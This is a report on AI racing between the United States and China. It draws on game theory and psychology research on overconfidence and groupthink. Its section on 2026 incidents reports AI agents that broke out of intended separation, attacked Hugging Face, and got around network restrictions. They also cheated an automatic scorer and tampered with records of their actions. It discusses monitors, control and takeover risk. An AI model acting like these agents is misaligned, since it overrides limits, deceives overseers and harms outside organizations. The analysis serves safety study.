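President Trump has said that the United States is "leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). The United States does lead in the best public models, computing capacity and private investment, which ciw.news puts at 23 times China's in 2025, but it does not lead in robots or the number of patents. Trump's prediction that the lead will continue matters more for a decision about racing, but it tells us little about what he privately expects, because politicians have reasons to sound certain about the future.

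Chinese developers have made both modest and bold claims. In its report on V4, DeepSeek admitted to being three to six months behind, although the benchmarks it had chosen suggested a gap of only two months. It may still have understated the gap, which CAISI estimated at eight months. Its later report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), gives the new model 74.2% on a software benchmark, ahead of Anthropic's Opus 5 at 74.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 73.0%. On a 500-task test, a lead of 0.2 points would be a single task. DeepSeek claims that the model matches or outperforms top proprietary models, but it also writes of "substantially closing the gap" with the best closed ones.

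Moonshot likewise claimed that Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models. A joint British and American government assessment then tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The model scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). So the claim wasn't true of every ability, but Moonshot may still have been right about the work most customers want done, and it may not have believed its own advertising.

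In public, the American president is confident, while Chinese companies' claims range from being a few months behind leading American models to matching or narrowly beating them. This is at most weak evidence of mutual optimism about who leads now. Both sides could still expect to win, because a company that is four months behind and gaining may expect to finish first.

Independent experts also disagree about the gap. Wang calls the American lead in models "undisputed", while Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calls the gap "narrow and fragile" in ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Both could be right, since a real lead can still be easy to lose. But a politician could quote Wang for reassurance or Sacks to argue for a bigger budget.

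### Overrated rivals

Governments also make the opposite mistake and speed up because they overestimate a rival, as the United States did with the missile gap and again with Japanese computing in the 1980s. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year program to build "fifth generation" computers that would reason like human experts. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that the United States could lose its lead in computing, and the US government launched a large AI program of its own, partly in response. The Japanese program ended without achieving its most ambitious goals.

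Kimi K3 may be a smaller example. ABC News reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, because American companies had released better models. Anyone who took the July ranking as a lasting measure of China's position overrated China, whereas the 2022 estimates of an American lead of at least three years underrated it.

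Americans may also overestimate how hard China is trying. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, though many people in Washington talk as if it were. An official who made that mistake could judge both countries' abilities correctly and still believe they were racing when they weren't.

These errors go in both directions, which we would expect if people trusted the latest evidence too much, but not if national vanity were the main problem. However, the examples are few, and people remember them because they were dramatic, so they can't show which error is more common.

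### What decision-makers believe

No study has measured how the American and Chinese leaders who set AI policy, or the executives who run the leading companies, privately rate their chances of winning. The nearest evidence is indirect. The officials Friedman studied were far too certain about world affairs, but they weren't asked about their own country's chances in an AI race. The political scientist Haifeng Huang has found that Chinese citizens overestimate their country's reputation abroad, but that finding concerns neither AI nor officials.

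An ordinary opinion poll wouldn't show whether either public is overconfident, because respondents may have different measures of AI leadership in mind. If most Americans said that the United States leads in AI and most Chinese people said that China does, it would look like national vanity on both sides, even though the Americans might have been thinking of chatbots and the Chinese of factories.

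A better survey would ask everyone about the same measure. Researchers could privately ask officials in both countries for the probability that a developer from their own country will have the highest score on Epoch's index on a particular date. If the two average answers added up to well over 100%, different definitions of leading couldn't explain the excess. Researchers could also ask the officials which measure they expect to decide the race, to find out how much of their disagreement is about the facts and how much is about which measure matters.

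## Groupthink and confidence inside AI companies and governments

Officials and executives usually estimate their chances of winning in meetings with colleagues who chose to work at the same organization, using reports that other people wrote. An organization can therefore become more confident of winning than its members would be if each had studied the evidence separately.

### Janis's theory

The psychologist Irving Janis popularized the word "groupthink" in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). It describes a close-knit group whose members want agreement so much that they stop examining alternatives properly. Janis thought this was most likely when the group was cut off from outsiders, had no set procedure for weighing options, and had a leader who revealed a preference early. Stress made it worse, especially if nobody expected to find a better plan than the leader's.

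Janis's best-known case is the Bay of Pigs. In April 1961 about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them within three days. President Kennedy's advisers had assumed the exiles could escape to the mountains if the landing failed, although some 80 miles of swamp lay in the way. One adviser, the historian Arthur Schlesinger, opposed the plan in memos but said little in the meetings. The president's brother took him aside and told him the decision was effectively made.

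Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members of the group feel invulnerable and never question their own morality. They explain away warnings and dismiss their opponents as wicked or weak. They keep their doubts to themselves, mistake silence for agreement and put pressure on anyone who disagrees. Some become "mindguards", who protect the leader from unwelcome views, as Robert Kennedy did for President Kennedy. Feeling invulnerable and underrating the opponent directly raise the group's estimate of its chances, and the other symptoms stop anyone from correcting it.

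Janis found the same pattern in the failure to prepare for Pearl Harbor, the decision to invade North Korea in 1950 and the escalation in Vietnam. He contrasted these with the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis. During the missile crisis, much the same team that had approved the Bay of Pigs landing debated its options far more carefully.

Later tests only partly supported the theory. In a 1977 laboratory study by Matie Flowers, groups whose leaders pushed their own view considered fewer solutions and fewer facts, but cohesive groups did no worse than others. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (1992) coded historians' accounts of government decisions and similarly found that poor procedures predicted the symptoms of groupthink, while cohesion and outside threats did not. These findings are a serious problem for Janis's theory because cohesion was central to it, but the advice that leaders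 keep their opinions to themselves at first is still quite well supported.

Janis also chose his main cases because they ended badly, a weakness his work shares with Van Evera's survey of wars. In 1998, Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam using newer records and argued that both presidents were making political calculations rather than giving in to their advisers' wish for harmony.

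### Other ways a group becomes too confident

Group polarization is a different process from groupthink, and the evidence for it is stronger. When people who already lean one way discuss a question, they tend to end up leaning further that way. In a 1969 experiment by Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni, French students who liked President de Gaulle liked him more after discussing him. This can happen without anyone suppressing doubts, because people hear new arguments for the side they already favor and want to favor it as strongly as the rest of the group does.

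Sometimes the shift is reasonable. Suppose five managers each put the chance of winning at 50%, then each hears good news that doubles the odds, raising their estimate to 67%. If the five pieces of news are independent, pooling them at a meeting gives odds of 32 to 1, or 97%. But if all five managers heard about the same test result from different people, the right estimate is still 67%. With logarithmic utility, a rival dividing the 1,000 units should race at 97% but accept an even split at 67%.

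An organization can also be overconfident because of who joins it. People who think a company will lose seldom apply to work there, so its employees' average estimate of its chances may be too high even before they discuss it with each other.

Finally, bad news may not reach leaders. Suppose five of a company's ten projects are going well and five badly. Two layers of managers pass on all the good news, but each layer passes on bad news only 70% of the time. The chief executive then hears about five successes and, on average, two or three failures, and concludes that two thirds of the projects are going well. Vague language can also make leaders overconfident. Before the Bay of Pigs, the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that the plan had a "fair chance" of success. The general responsible for the phrase later said it had meant about 30%, but Kennedy had not understood it that way.

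Anonymous estimates of the chance of winning could help to tell these causes apart.

| Cause | What anonymous estimates would probably look like |
|---|---|
| Groupthink, where people hide doubts | Lower than what the same people say in meetings |
| Group polarization | Higher after discussion than before |
| Hiring believers | High from each person's first day |
| Filtered reporting | Higher among leaders than among the people doing the work |

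### Whether groups correct individual biases

Averaging a group's estimates reduces errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everyone shares. Suppose ten advisers overestimate their side's chances by an average of 10 percentage points, and their individual errors have a standard deviation of 15 points. Averaging their estimates cuts the random error to about 5 points but leaves the 10-point bias unchanged. A leader could easily mistake the advisers' fairly close agreement for a sign that they are right.

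In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) compared individuals and groups in three large experiments on biases that make people favor tougher foreign policies. People tend to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it (reactive devaluation), to assume that harmful acts were deliberate, and to gamble when they face losses. Some participants decided alone, some in groups of equals and some in groups with a leader. Both kinds of group were about as biased as the individuals, and diverse groups were no less biased than uniform ones.

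This is evidence against the idea that meetings cure bias, and also against the idea, suggested by polarization, that they reliably make it worse. It doesn't test Janis's theory very well, since people in a short experiment have no careers or friendships that depend on agreeing. None of the three biases is overconfidence about winning, but they could still cause a race. Suppose one rival offers to split the 1,000 units equally, and the second values its 500 units as if they were only 400 because of who made the offer. The confidence in winning that the second rival needs before it will race then falls from 90% to 87% with logarithmic utility, and from 70% to 62% with square-root utility.

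In a 2022 article from Harvard, Kertzer applied the result to Russia's war in Ukraine. He suggested that group deliberation probably wouldn't have made Vladimir Putin less willing to take further risks after the invasion went badly. This is a guess about Putin's advisers based on experiments with other people. The Canadian intelligence analysts described earlier also worked in groups, but they were underconfident, so it probably matters whether members have to defend their estimates to someone who will challenge them.

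A leader's choice of advisers also partly determines what a government decides. In a talk at the University of Michigan (2022), Kertzer described a study of 2,881 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. The researchers used machine learning to estimate how inclined each of 1,073 decision-makers was to use force. In the published version, presidents were more likely to choose conflict when hawks dominated the debate, even after allowing for the president's own views. The study is good evidence that advisers matter in this way, although hawks are not necessarily overconfident. *No Substitute for Experience* (2017) argues from the American wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003 that experienced advisers do not make up for an inexperienced president, who is less able to supervise them.

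### What to expect inside AI companies

AI companies meet several of Janis's conditions for groupthink. They keep their best work secret, they are under intense pressure, and many of their employees share the unusual belief that they are building the most important technology in history. If employees also think their company would build it more safely than any rival, they hold something close to the unquestioned belief in the group's own morality that Janis described.

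Secrecy could cause overconfidence even without groupthink. Suppose two companies are equally advanced, and each uses a new model internally for four months before releasing it. If employees compare their own newest model with the best one their rival has released, both companies will think they are four months ahead. They could avoid the mistake by remembering that the rival has unreleased models too, but this may be easy to forget when they can't see those models and use their own every day.

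Several researchers at AI companies have written that the recent pace of progress shocked them. This surprise may add to overconfidence, because unexpectedly fast progress can lead each developer to think it has pulled ahead, as in the earlier example.

The effect of equity is harder to predict. Employees who own shares have a reason to believe that their company will win and to keep quiet about anything that might lower the share price. But a risk-averse person whose whole fortune is in one company should find a guaranteed share of the winnings attractive. Epoch AI tracks funding rounds in which existing shareholders, such as employees, sell shares. Economists could study who sells and who keeps their shares, much as they have studied executives' stock options, though the results would be just as hard to interpret.

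If the companies kept their strongest models for internal use, outsiders would have even fewer chances to find that a model was worse than its developers thought, or that a rival's was better.

### Open dissent

If groupthink were strong in AI companies, we would expect few employees to criticize the race in public, which was roughly the situation in June 2024. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a letter from current and former employees, warned of risks as grave as human extinction. It had 13 signers, six of them anonymous. According to Time, the signers complained that companies had to disclose so little to governments that the real capabilities of their systems stayed secret.

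Two years later, far more people were willing to sign *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on July 28. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing the automation of AI research, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. A few days later, the programmer Simon Willison put the number of signers at 1,324, all of them employees of leading AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported that they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

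The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes estimates of how many employees signed in the first day:

| Company | Signers | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The staff numbers come from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough. They also don't show what the other 96% think, since people can agree with a letter without signing it.

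The statement is good evidence that employees can voice alarm about the speed of AI development without being driven out, but weaker evidence that they think independently. The signing rate was highest at Anthropic, where the chief executive and several co-founders signed and the company endorsed the text, so some employees may have been following their leaders. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), 267 of the 1,134 signers were anonymous, so almost a quarter apparently saw some risk in giving their names, even with that much support from company leaders.

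Several signers hoped the letter would show employees how many of their colleagues agreed with them. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the letter "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. If people privately wanted a slower pace but thought that others didn't, the letter would have broken the kind of false unanimity that Janis described.

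By November the disagreement had sharpened. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are.

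That complaint is what we would expect if bad news were filtered out before it reached leaders, because they would then be more optimistic than the people doing the work. But Mills relied on a little over two dozen sources, who may not be typical. Executives have also publicly voiced some of the same fears, so they may have heard the bad news and weighed it differently. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage.

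### Fear of the technology and confidence in winning

None of these employees said their company was likely to lose. Someone can be terrified of what a company is building and still be sure that the company will build it first.

In the 1,000-unit model, beliefs about winning and beliefs about catastrophe affect the decision separately. Suppose two employees both think, perhaps overconfidently, that their company has a 98% chance of beating its rivals, but one puts the risk of a catastrophe at 2% and the other at 10%. If a catastrophe is as bad as losing, the first sees a 96% chance of getting the prize and the second an 88% chance. With logarithmic utility, the first would race rather than accept an even split, and the second would accept the split.

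Some signers wanted to stay ahead. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, supported the statement but wrote that the United States should "maintain its edge in AI" and not slow down while competitors advance. According to Willison, Amodei has also warned of authoritarian governments building models more powerful than American ones.

The statement attributes the pace to "intense competitive pressure" rather than to anyone's confidence. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also reports that no company thinks it can risk slowing down alone. Both accounts sound more like fear of falling behind than overconfidence, although people explaining their own employer's behavior may prefer to blame the competition.

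Support for slowing down can also come from confidence. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect companies that are already ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that are level can slow down together. If one is ahead, the firm behind goes at full speed until it catches up, while the leader eventually pauses to wait for safety research or its rival. The firms in the model can see who leads. If they couldn't, two firms that believed in pacing might both race if each wrongly thought it was behind, or both pause if each wrongly thought it was ahead. Within a company that has accepted the case for restraint, an inflated view of its own position could therefore help by making a pause more likely.

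### Governments and the official story of a race

Governments have versions of these problems too. *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026) describes how successive American presidents and technology executives have repeated that democracies must beat China to the most advanced AI or face strategic defeat. It argues that putting AI to use across the economy matters more, and that China may be years ahead at this. It also cites a survey in which 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States and other Western democracies. The essay is part of a series that the Stimson Center, a think tank, created to challenge groupthink in American foreign policy.

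A common slogan is weak evidence of groupthink, just as an open letter is weak evidence against it. Politicians who privately disagree may repeat the same line because it wins votes or funding. This line is also about how terrible losing would be, so a president could believe it and still think the country's chances of winning were poor.

However, unlike most dissent about safety, Klaassen and McDonald's argument bears on confidence in winning. The American officials in the earlier example put their chance of winning at 75% because they were 80% sure that computing capacity would decide the race. If the essay persuaded them that robots and electricity were just as likely to decide it, their estimate would fall to 60%.

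Some politicians have backed the employees. US congressman Gottheimer (2026) endorsed the letter in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* and called for mandatory rules after AI models escaped their training environments and hacked outside organizations. Members of Congress can speak freely, but an intelligence officer who thinks a classified estimate of China's progress is wrong can't publish a rebuttal, and Chinese officials have even less room to disagree in public. We can therefore infer almost nothing about how confident either group is from its lack of an open letter. Researchers studied American presidents and their advisers using records that end in 1988, and historians may wait just as long to read what today's officials said to each other about AI.

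## Overconfidence about controlling powerful AI

A company or government that builds the most powerful AI first gains little if it can't control it. Rivals can therefore correctly judge their chances of beating each other and still make the mistake of racing, because they overestimate their ability to control the AI they would build.

### Langer's experiments

In *The Illusion of Control* (1975), the psychologist Ellen Langer defined the illusion as expecting a higher chance of success than the objective odds justify. She predicted that people would feel this unjustified confidence when a game of chance resembled a game of skill, for example because they had chosen their own lottery ticket or faced a nervous opponent.

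Clark and Wohl (2021) describe one of Langer's lottery studies. Some participants learned their ticket number gradually over several days, and others learned it all at once. On the day of the draw, everyone could swap their ticket for one in another lottery with obviously better odds. In the first group, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% in the second. The first group was also more confident of winning, although learning the number gradually did not improve their odds. If involvement raises confidence in this way, people who have spent years working on an AI system may overrate their control over it, although they also know the system best.

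Refusing to trade a lottery ticket isn't clear evidence of overconfidence, however. Bar-Hillel and Neter found that fewer than half of students would swap a lottery ticket for another one plus a little money, while over 90% would swap a pen on the same terms. Their experiments ruled out overrating of one's own ticket as the explanation. The students seem to have feared regretting the trade if their original ticket won.

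Other researchers have had trouble reproducing Langer's results. *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a blog post, quotes a 1995 paper by Kühberger and colleagues, whose four attempts all failed. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments and found that letting people choose rarely made them feel more likely to win.

In 2011, Francesca Gino, Amanda Sharek and Don Moore found that people tend to overestimate their control when they have little and underestimate it when they have a lot, as we would expect if people are unsure how much control they have and guess somewhere in the middle. We therefore can't use psychology to determine whether AI developers are overconfident about control unless we already know roughly how much they have. But the finding suggests they are most likely to overestimate it when they have very little, which is when the mistake is most dangerous.

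### Winning and keeping control

A rival's chance of getting the prize is p × c, where p is its chance of winning the race and c is the chance that the winner controls the AI it builds.

In the 1,000-unit example, two rivals with logarithmic utility who are each 90% sure of winning can't agree on a split, because each demands 501 units. That calculation treats the winner as certain to keep control. If each rival also sees a 10% chance of losing control after winning, it puts its chance of getting the prize at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the certainty equivalent of racing falls to 1,000^0.81, or about 269 units. Together the rivals now demand only 538 of the 1,000 units, so a deal is possible.

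| Believed chance of controlling the AI | Smallest acceptable share if 90% sure of winning | Smallest acceptable share if 99% sure of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 501 | 933 |
| 98% | 443 | 814 |
| 90% | 269 | 471 |
| 80% | 145 | 238 |
| 50% | 22 | 31 |

Even rivals who are each 99% sure of beating the other can settle if they are strongly risk-averse and both think there is a 10% chance of losing control. With square-root utility, which is less risk-averse, rivals who are 90% sure of winning would each still ask for 666 units, and they couldn't agree until they put the risk of losing control at about 22.5%.

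Rivals can have room for a deal even if only one of them doubts it can control its AI. If A is sure of its control and B admits a 10% risk of losing control, they would accept no less than 501 and 269 units, which leaves 230 to bargain over. But A can then push B down to 269, so B has a reason to hide its doubts. Rivals may therefore sound more confident about control in public than they are.

The calculation also assumes that settling removes the danger. If the rivals agree to split the profits but then build the same AI with the same 10% risk, each rival's share is as uncertain as the prize, and its demand goes back up to 501. For the calculation to hold, the settlement has to make the AI safer, perhaps by allowing more time for testing.

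A company can also overestimate p × c by combining the best parts of two different plans. Suppose it has a 90% chance of winning and a 60% chance of controlling the result if it works at full speed, but a 60% chance of winning and a 90% chance of control if it works carefully. Its chance of getting the prize is 54% under either plan, which makes racing worth 42 units. An executive who combines the 90% figures from both plans will put that chance at 81% and value racing at 269 units.

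### If losing control is worse than losing the race

The figure of 269 units is based on the assumption that a rival that loses control of its AI ends up no worse off than one that loses the race. That assumption is false if the AI kills everyone.

Suppose instead that losing control ruins both rivals, and that the risk of it is 10% whoever wins. Suppose also that the utility gap between losing the race and losing control is the same size as the gap between winning and losing the race. A rival 90% sure of winning should then value the race at 135 units. If the gap between losing the race and losing control is ten times as large, the race is worth less than the single unit the rival already has.

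Even a rival certain to beat its opponent would need to be very sure of its control before it turned down an even split.

| How much worse losing control is than losing the race (winning is 1 better) | Highest risk at which racing makes sense |
|---|---|
| No worse | 10% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 0.1% |

A belief that the risk is below 0.1% would be very hard to justify for a technology nobody has built. The national security officials in Friedman's study were wrong more than a quarter of the time when they said they were certain. Overprecision may matter more in judging this risk than in judging who is ahead, because a small absolute error in a tiny probability can reverse the decision.

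### Control over AI and control over a rival

Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race has three dangers: a country might lose the race, the race might cause a war, or humans might lose control of the AI. On the third danger, they argue that developers train an AI system by rewarding what it does, largely without knowing why it does it, so a system that behaves well in training may behave differently elsewhere. Some systems can already detect when someone is testing them. Almost any goal is easier for a system to achieve if it has more resources and isn't switched off, so a system whose goals differ from ours has a reason to resist us.

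Racing makes powerful AI harder to control. A rival can raise its chance of winning by neglecting safety, because that lets it build AI faster, but neglecting safety also lowers its chance of controlling the AI. Racing also takes time and money away from safety research, encourages secrecy and makes cooperation harder.

Rendall and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might underrate the danger. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, so they never ask whether anyone could control it. Or early success in controlling AI may make them complacent, as decades without a nuclear war have done. Rendall and colleagues also quote a warning that officials might race without underrating the danger, knowingly accepting a double-digit risk of losing control rather than falling behind.

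*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 Cairo Review essay by the technology analyst Paul Triolo, is mostly about controlling China's progress in AI rather than controlling AI itself. Triolo argues that the United States wrongly thinks it can hold back China's AI by restricting its access to chips. Chinese companies built strong models anyway, and the restrictions pushed China to develop its own chip industry. In this report's terms, the mistake he describes is an overestimate of p.

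Triolo's argument looks stronger for models than for chips. Chinese models got closer to American ones after the essay appeared, but Huawei still can't make nearly enough good chips, so the restrictions may have preserved more of America's advantage than Triolo allowed.

Triolo also argues that treating China as a rival to contain has kept it out of efforts to agree on safety rules, which cannot work worldwide without it. The essay cites Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who warned in 2017 that a race between the US and China could create a "perfect storm for safety catastrophes". A policy meant to win the race may therefore make the winner's AI harder to control.

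### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, many AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate found a way to communicate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so they could cheat it. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions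 beyond what they note in the text.

Anthropic had problems too. It reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three in which its models had reached real computer systems outside the test, according to the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) ("OpenAI again pauses training of frontier models"). That is about one run in 47,000. Large companies carry out many runs, and at the same rate, a million would produce about 21 such incidents.

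*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. OpenAI paused again in September after an agent got around network restrictions during training. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to need more pauses. Training resumed on October 1.

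A single failure doesn't prove that OpenAI was overconfident. But the July incident involved hundreds of agents over several days and surprised even professionals who study such risks, which suggests that many people had misjudged what was possible.

### Why developers might keep control

The best argument for confidence is that developers learn from failures while the stakes are still fairly low. The July attack lasted for days. In September, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a human reviewer heard about it three minutes later, according to 北京商报. OpenAI called the incident less serious than earlier ones, blocked the route in two independent ways and abandoned that training run.

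OpenAI has since gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safeguards for every stage from training to public release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* ("OpenAI announces safety measures for AI in development in three stages"), a 2026 article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that training now takes place offline and that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes letting four outside organizations, including METR, examine its models and safeguards from inside the company.

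The July agents also weren't trying to outwit people. They tampered with some records of their actions, but in the cases the investigators saw, they did so to fool the automatic scorer. The investigators could still read the agents' reasoning. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, so the models might have behaved better in ordinary use.

This is a good argument that developers can control today's systems, but a weaker one that they could control the systems that would win a race. A monitor's record includes only the incidents somebody noticed, so a 15-minute response to those is not evidence about the ones it missed. According to The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has conceded that monitoring models by reading their reasoning is becoming less reliable. Researchers also told Axios, in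 *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

OpenAI would like to have a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, before it continues training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says it is hard to make safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Nobody can safely test whether they would lose control of an AI that could take over, whereas engineers can test a plane many times before it carries passengers.

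### Whether confidence fell

Some people said the July incident had changed their minds. Cotra (2026), in *the hugging face attack surprised me*, lists five things the investigator had been badly wrong about, including the number of agents and their willingness to sacrifice their own tasks for the group. Cotra calls the incident "far more severe than I expected" and thinks that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company.

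OpenAI's language also became less confident. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* admits that the company's agents moved beyond their intended boundaries "despite existing controls". In September, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki also said that OpenAI would hold back further scaling if necessary but couldn't solve the problem alone.

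It is less clear that the incidents caused this. People who were already worried may have found a better occasion to say so. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, recalls wondering one night in 2023 how to alert people to the prospect of machines smarter than humans. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, left the industry that month, fearing that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. But employees who resign tend to be the most worried, just as people who found companies tend to be optimists.

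None of these people published a probability of keeping control both before and after July, so we can't tell how far their confidence fell. How far it should have fallen depends on how likely they thought such an incident was if their methods worked and if they didn't. Suppose a company was 95% sure that its methods would control far more capable AI. If it thinks an incident like July's had a 10% chance of happening if the methods are good enough and an 80% chance if they aren't, its confidence should fall to 70%. If it has a 90% chance of winning, the value of the race then drops from 367 units to 79. A company that blames one badly designed test may think the incident was equally likely either way, in which case its confidence shouldn't change.

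The pauses are better evidence than the statements because they slowed OpenAI down. But they were short, and OpenAI kept pursuing more powerful systems. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, proposes limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" but also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

In September, President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China "by a lot". Condon reports that Trump thinks fears about AI are overblown. If so, he was confident about both p and c at a time when OpenAI's chief scientist was publicly worried about c.

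## Does overconfidence or fear of falling behind drive AI racing?

President Trump justified not slowing down by saying that the United States is far ahead. AI companies more often say that someone would overtake them if they slowed down. Both beliefs can lead to racing, but they call for different remedies. An overconfident government might settle if it judged its chances better, but one that fears falling behind might still race, even with a perfect estimate of its chances, until it could be sure that its rivals would stop too.

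### Both explanations at full strength

Risk-averse rivals give up a lot by racing, and overconfidence could explain why they do it anyway. In the example of dividing 1,000 units, evenly matched rivals with logarithmic utility would each accept 32 units rather than race. They would turn down an even split of 500 each if both were about 90% sure of winning, and the studies of security officials and business founders show that people often feel that sure when they shouldn't.

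The argument that fear drives racing starts from the premise that no one is offering 500 units. Suppose a rival that holds back is certain to lose, because the other side will keep building in secret. Holding back is then worth u(L), and racing is worth p × u(W) + (1 − p) × u(L), which is more whenever p is above zero. A rival with a 5% chance of winning values the race at 1.4 units and holding back at 1, so it should race even though it correctly expects to lose.

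*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay that argues against this view, quotes two people who hold it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind", and that any treaty would be too easy to break. Hunter Ash argues that a country can build nuclear weapons and keep them in reserve to deter an attack, but that building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, so a country that didn't build one would have nothing to retaliate with.

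On this view the race is a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The essay replies with a small model. Winning is worth W, losing costs the same amount, and a catastrophe costs D. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes. If one side builds it alone, and has a chance q of losing control of it, that side can expect

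(1 − q) × W − q × D

If one side holds back, the other gains by racing only if the probability of catastrophe, q, is below W / (W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from a catastrophe. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the limit is 10%. Above that limit, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt.

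A side that builds alone has no rival to beat, so the limit doesn't depend on who would win a race. Overconfidence about winning therefore can't turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, though overconfidence about controlling the AI can.

A stag hunt can still end in a race, because holding back doesn't remove the danger if the other side is going to build superintelligence anyway. The central argument of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is that a disaster caused by whoever finishes first would also ruin whoever waited, so the risk of disaster is no reason to wait and only the fear of coming second remains. This is compatible with the stag hunt argument. The danger of catastrophe can restrain a country that expects its rival to hold back, but not one that expects its rival to race, unless joining the race would itself make a disaster more likely.

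Each side's decision to race depends heavily on what it expects the other to do, and racing can change those expectations. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate what the winner would gain, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A country that races because it fears a rival's program may therefore help create that program.

### Models in which everyone judges correctly

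In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Dziuda explained in an interview with UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

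Suppose five equally matched firms are racing to build AGI. AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it if all goes well, but there is a 40% chance of a catastrophe that costs every firm 300. Winning therefore has an expected value of 60 − 120 = −60. A firm that drops out while the others continue can expect −120. A firm that stays in has a one-in-five chance of gaining the 60, so it can expect −108. Every firm stays in, although all of them would be better off if they all stopped.

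The example assumes that one firm's exit doesn't change the risk of catastrophe. If leaving cut that risk by more than four percentage points, the firm would do better to leave. Firms might well underestimate how much their own exit would reduce the risk, which is a different error from overestimating their chances of winning.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use the model to explain why executives invest billions in building AI while warning about it and asking for regulation. Shared rules would reduce the pressure to cut corners, so a firm that fears its competitors may sincerely want rules it wouldn't follow alone.

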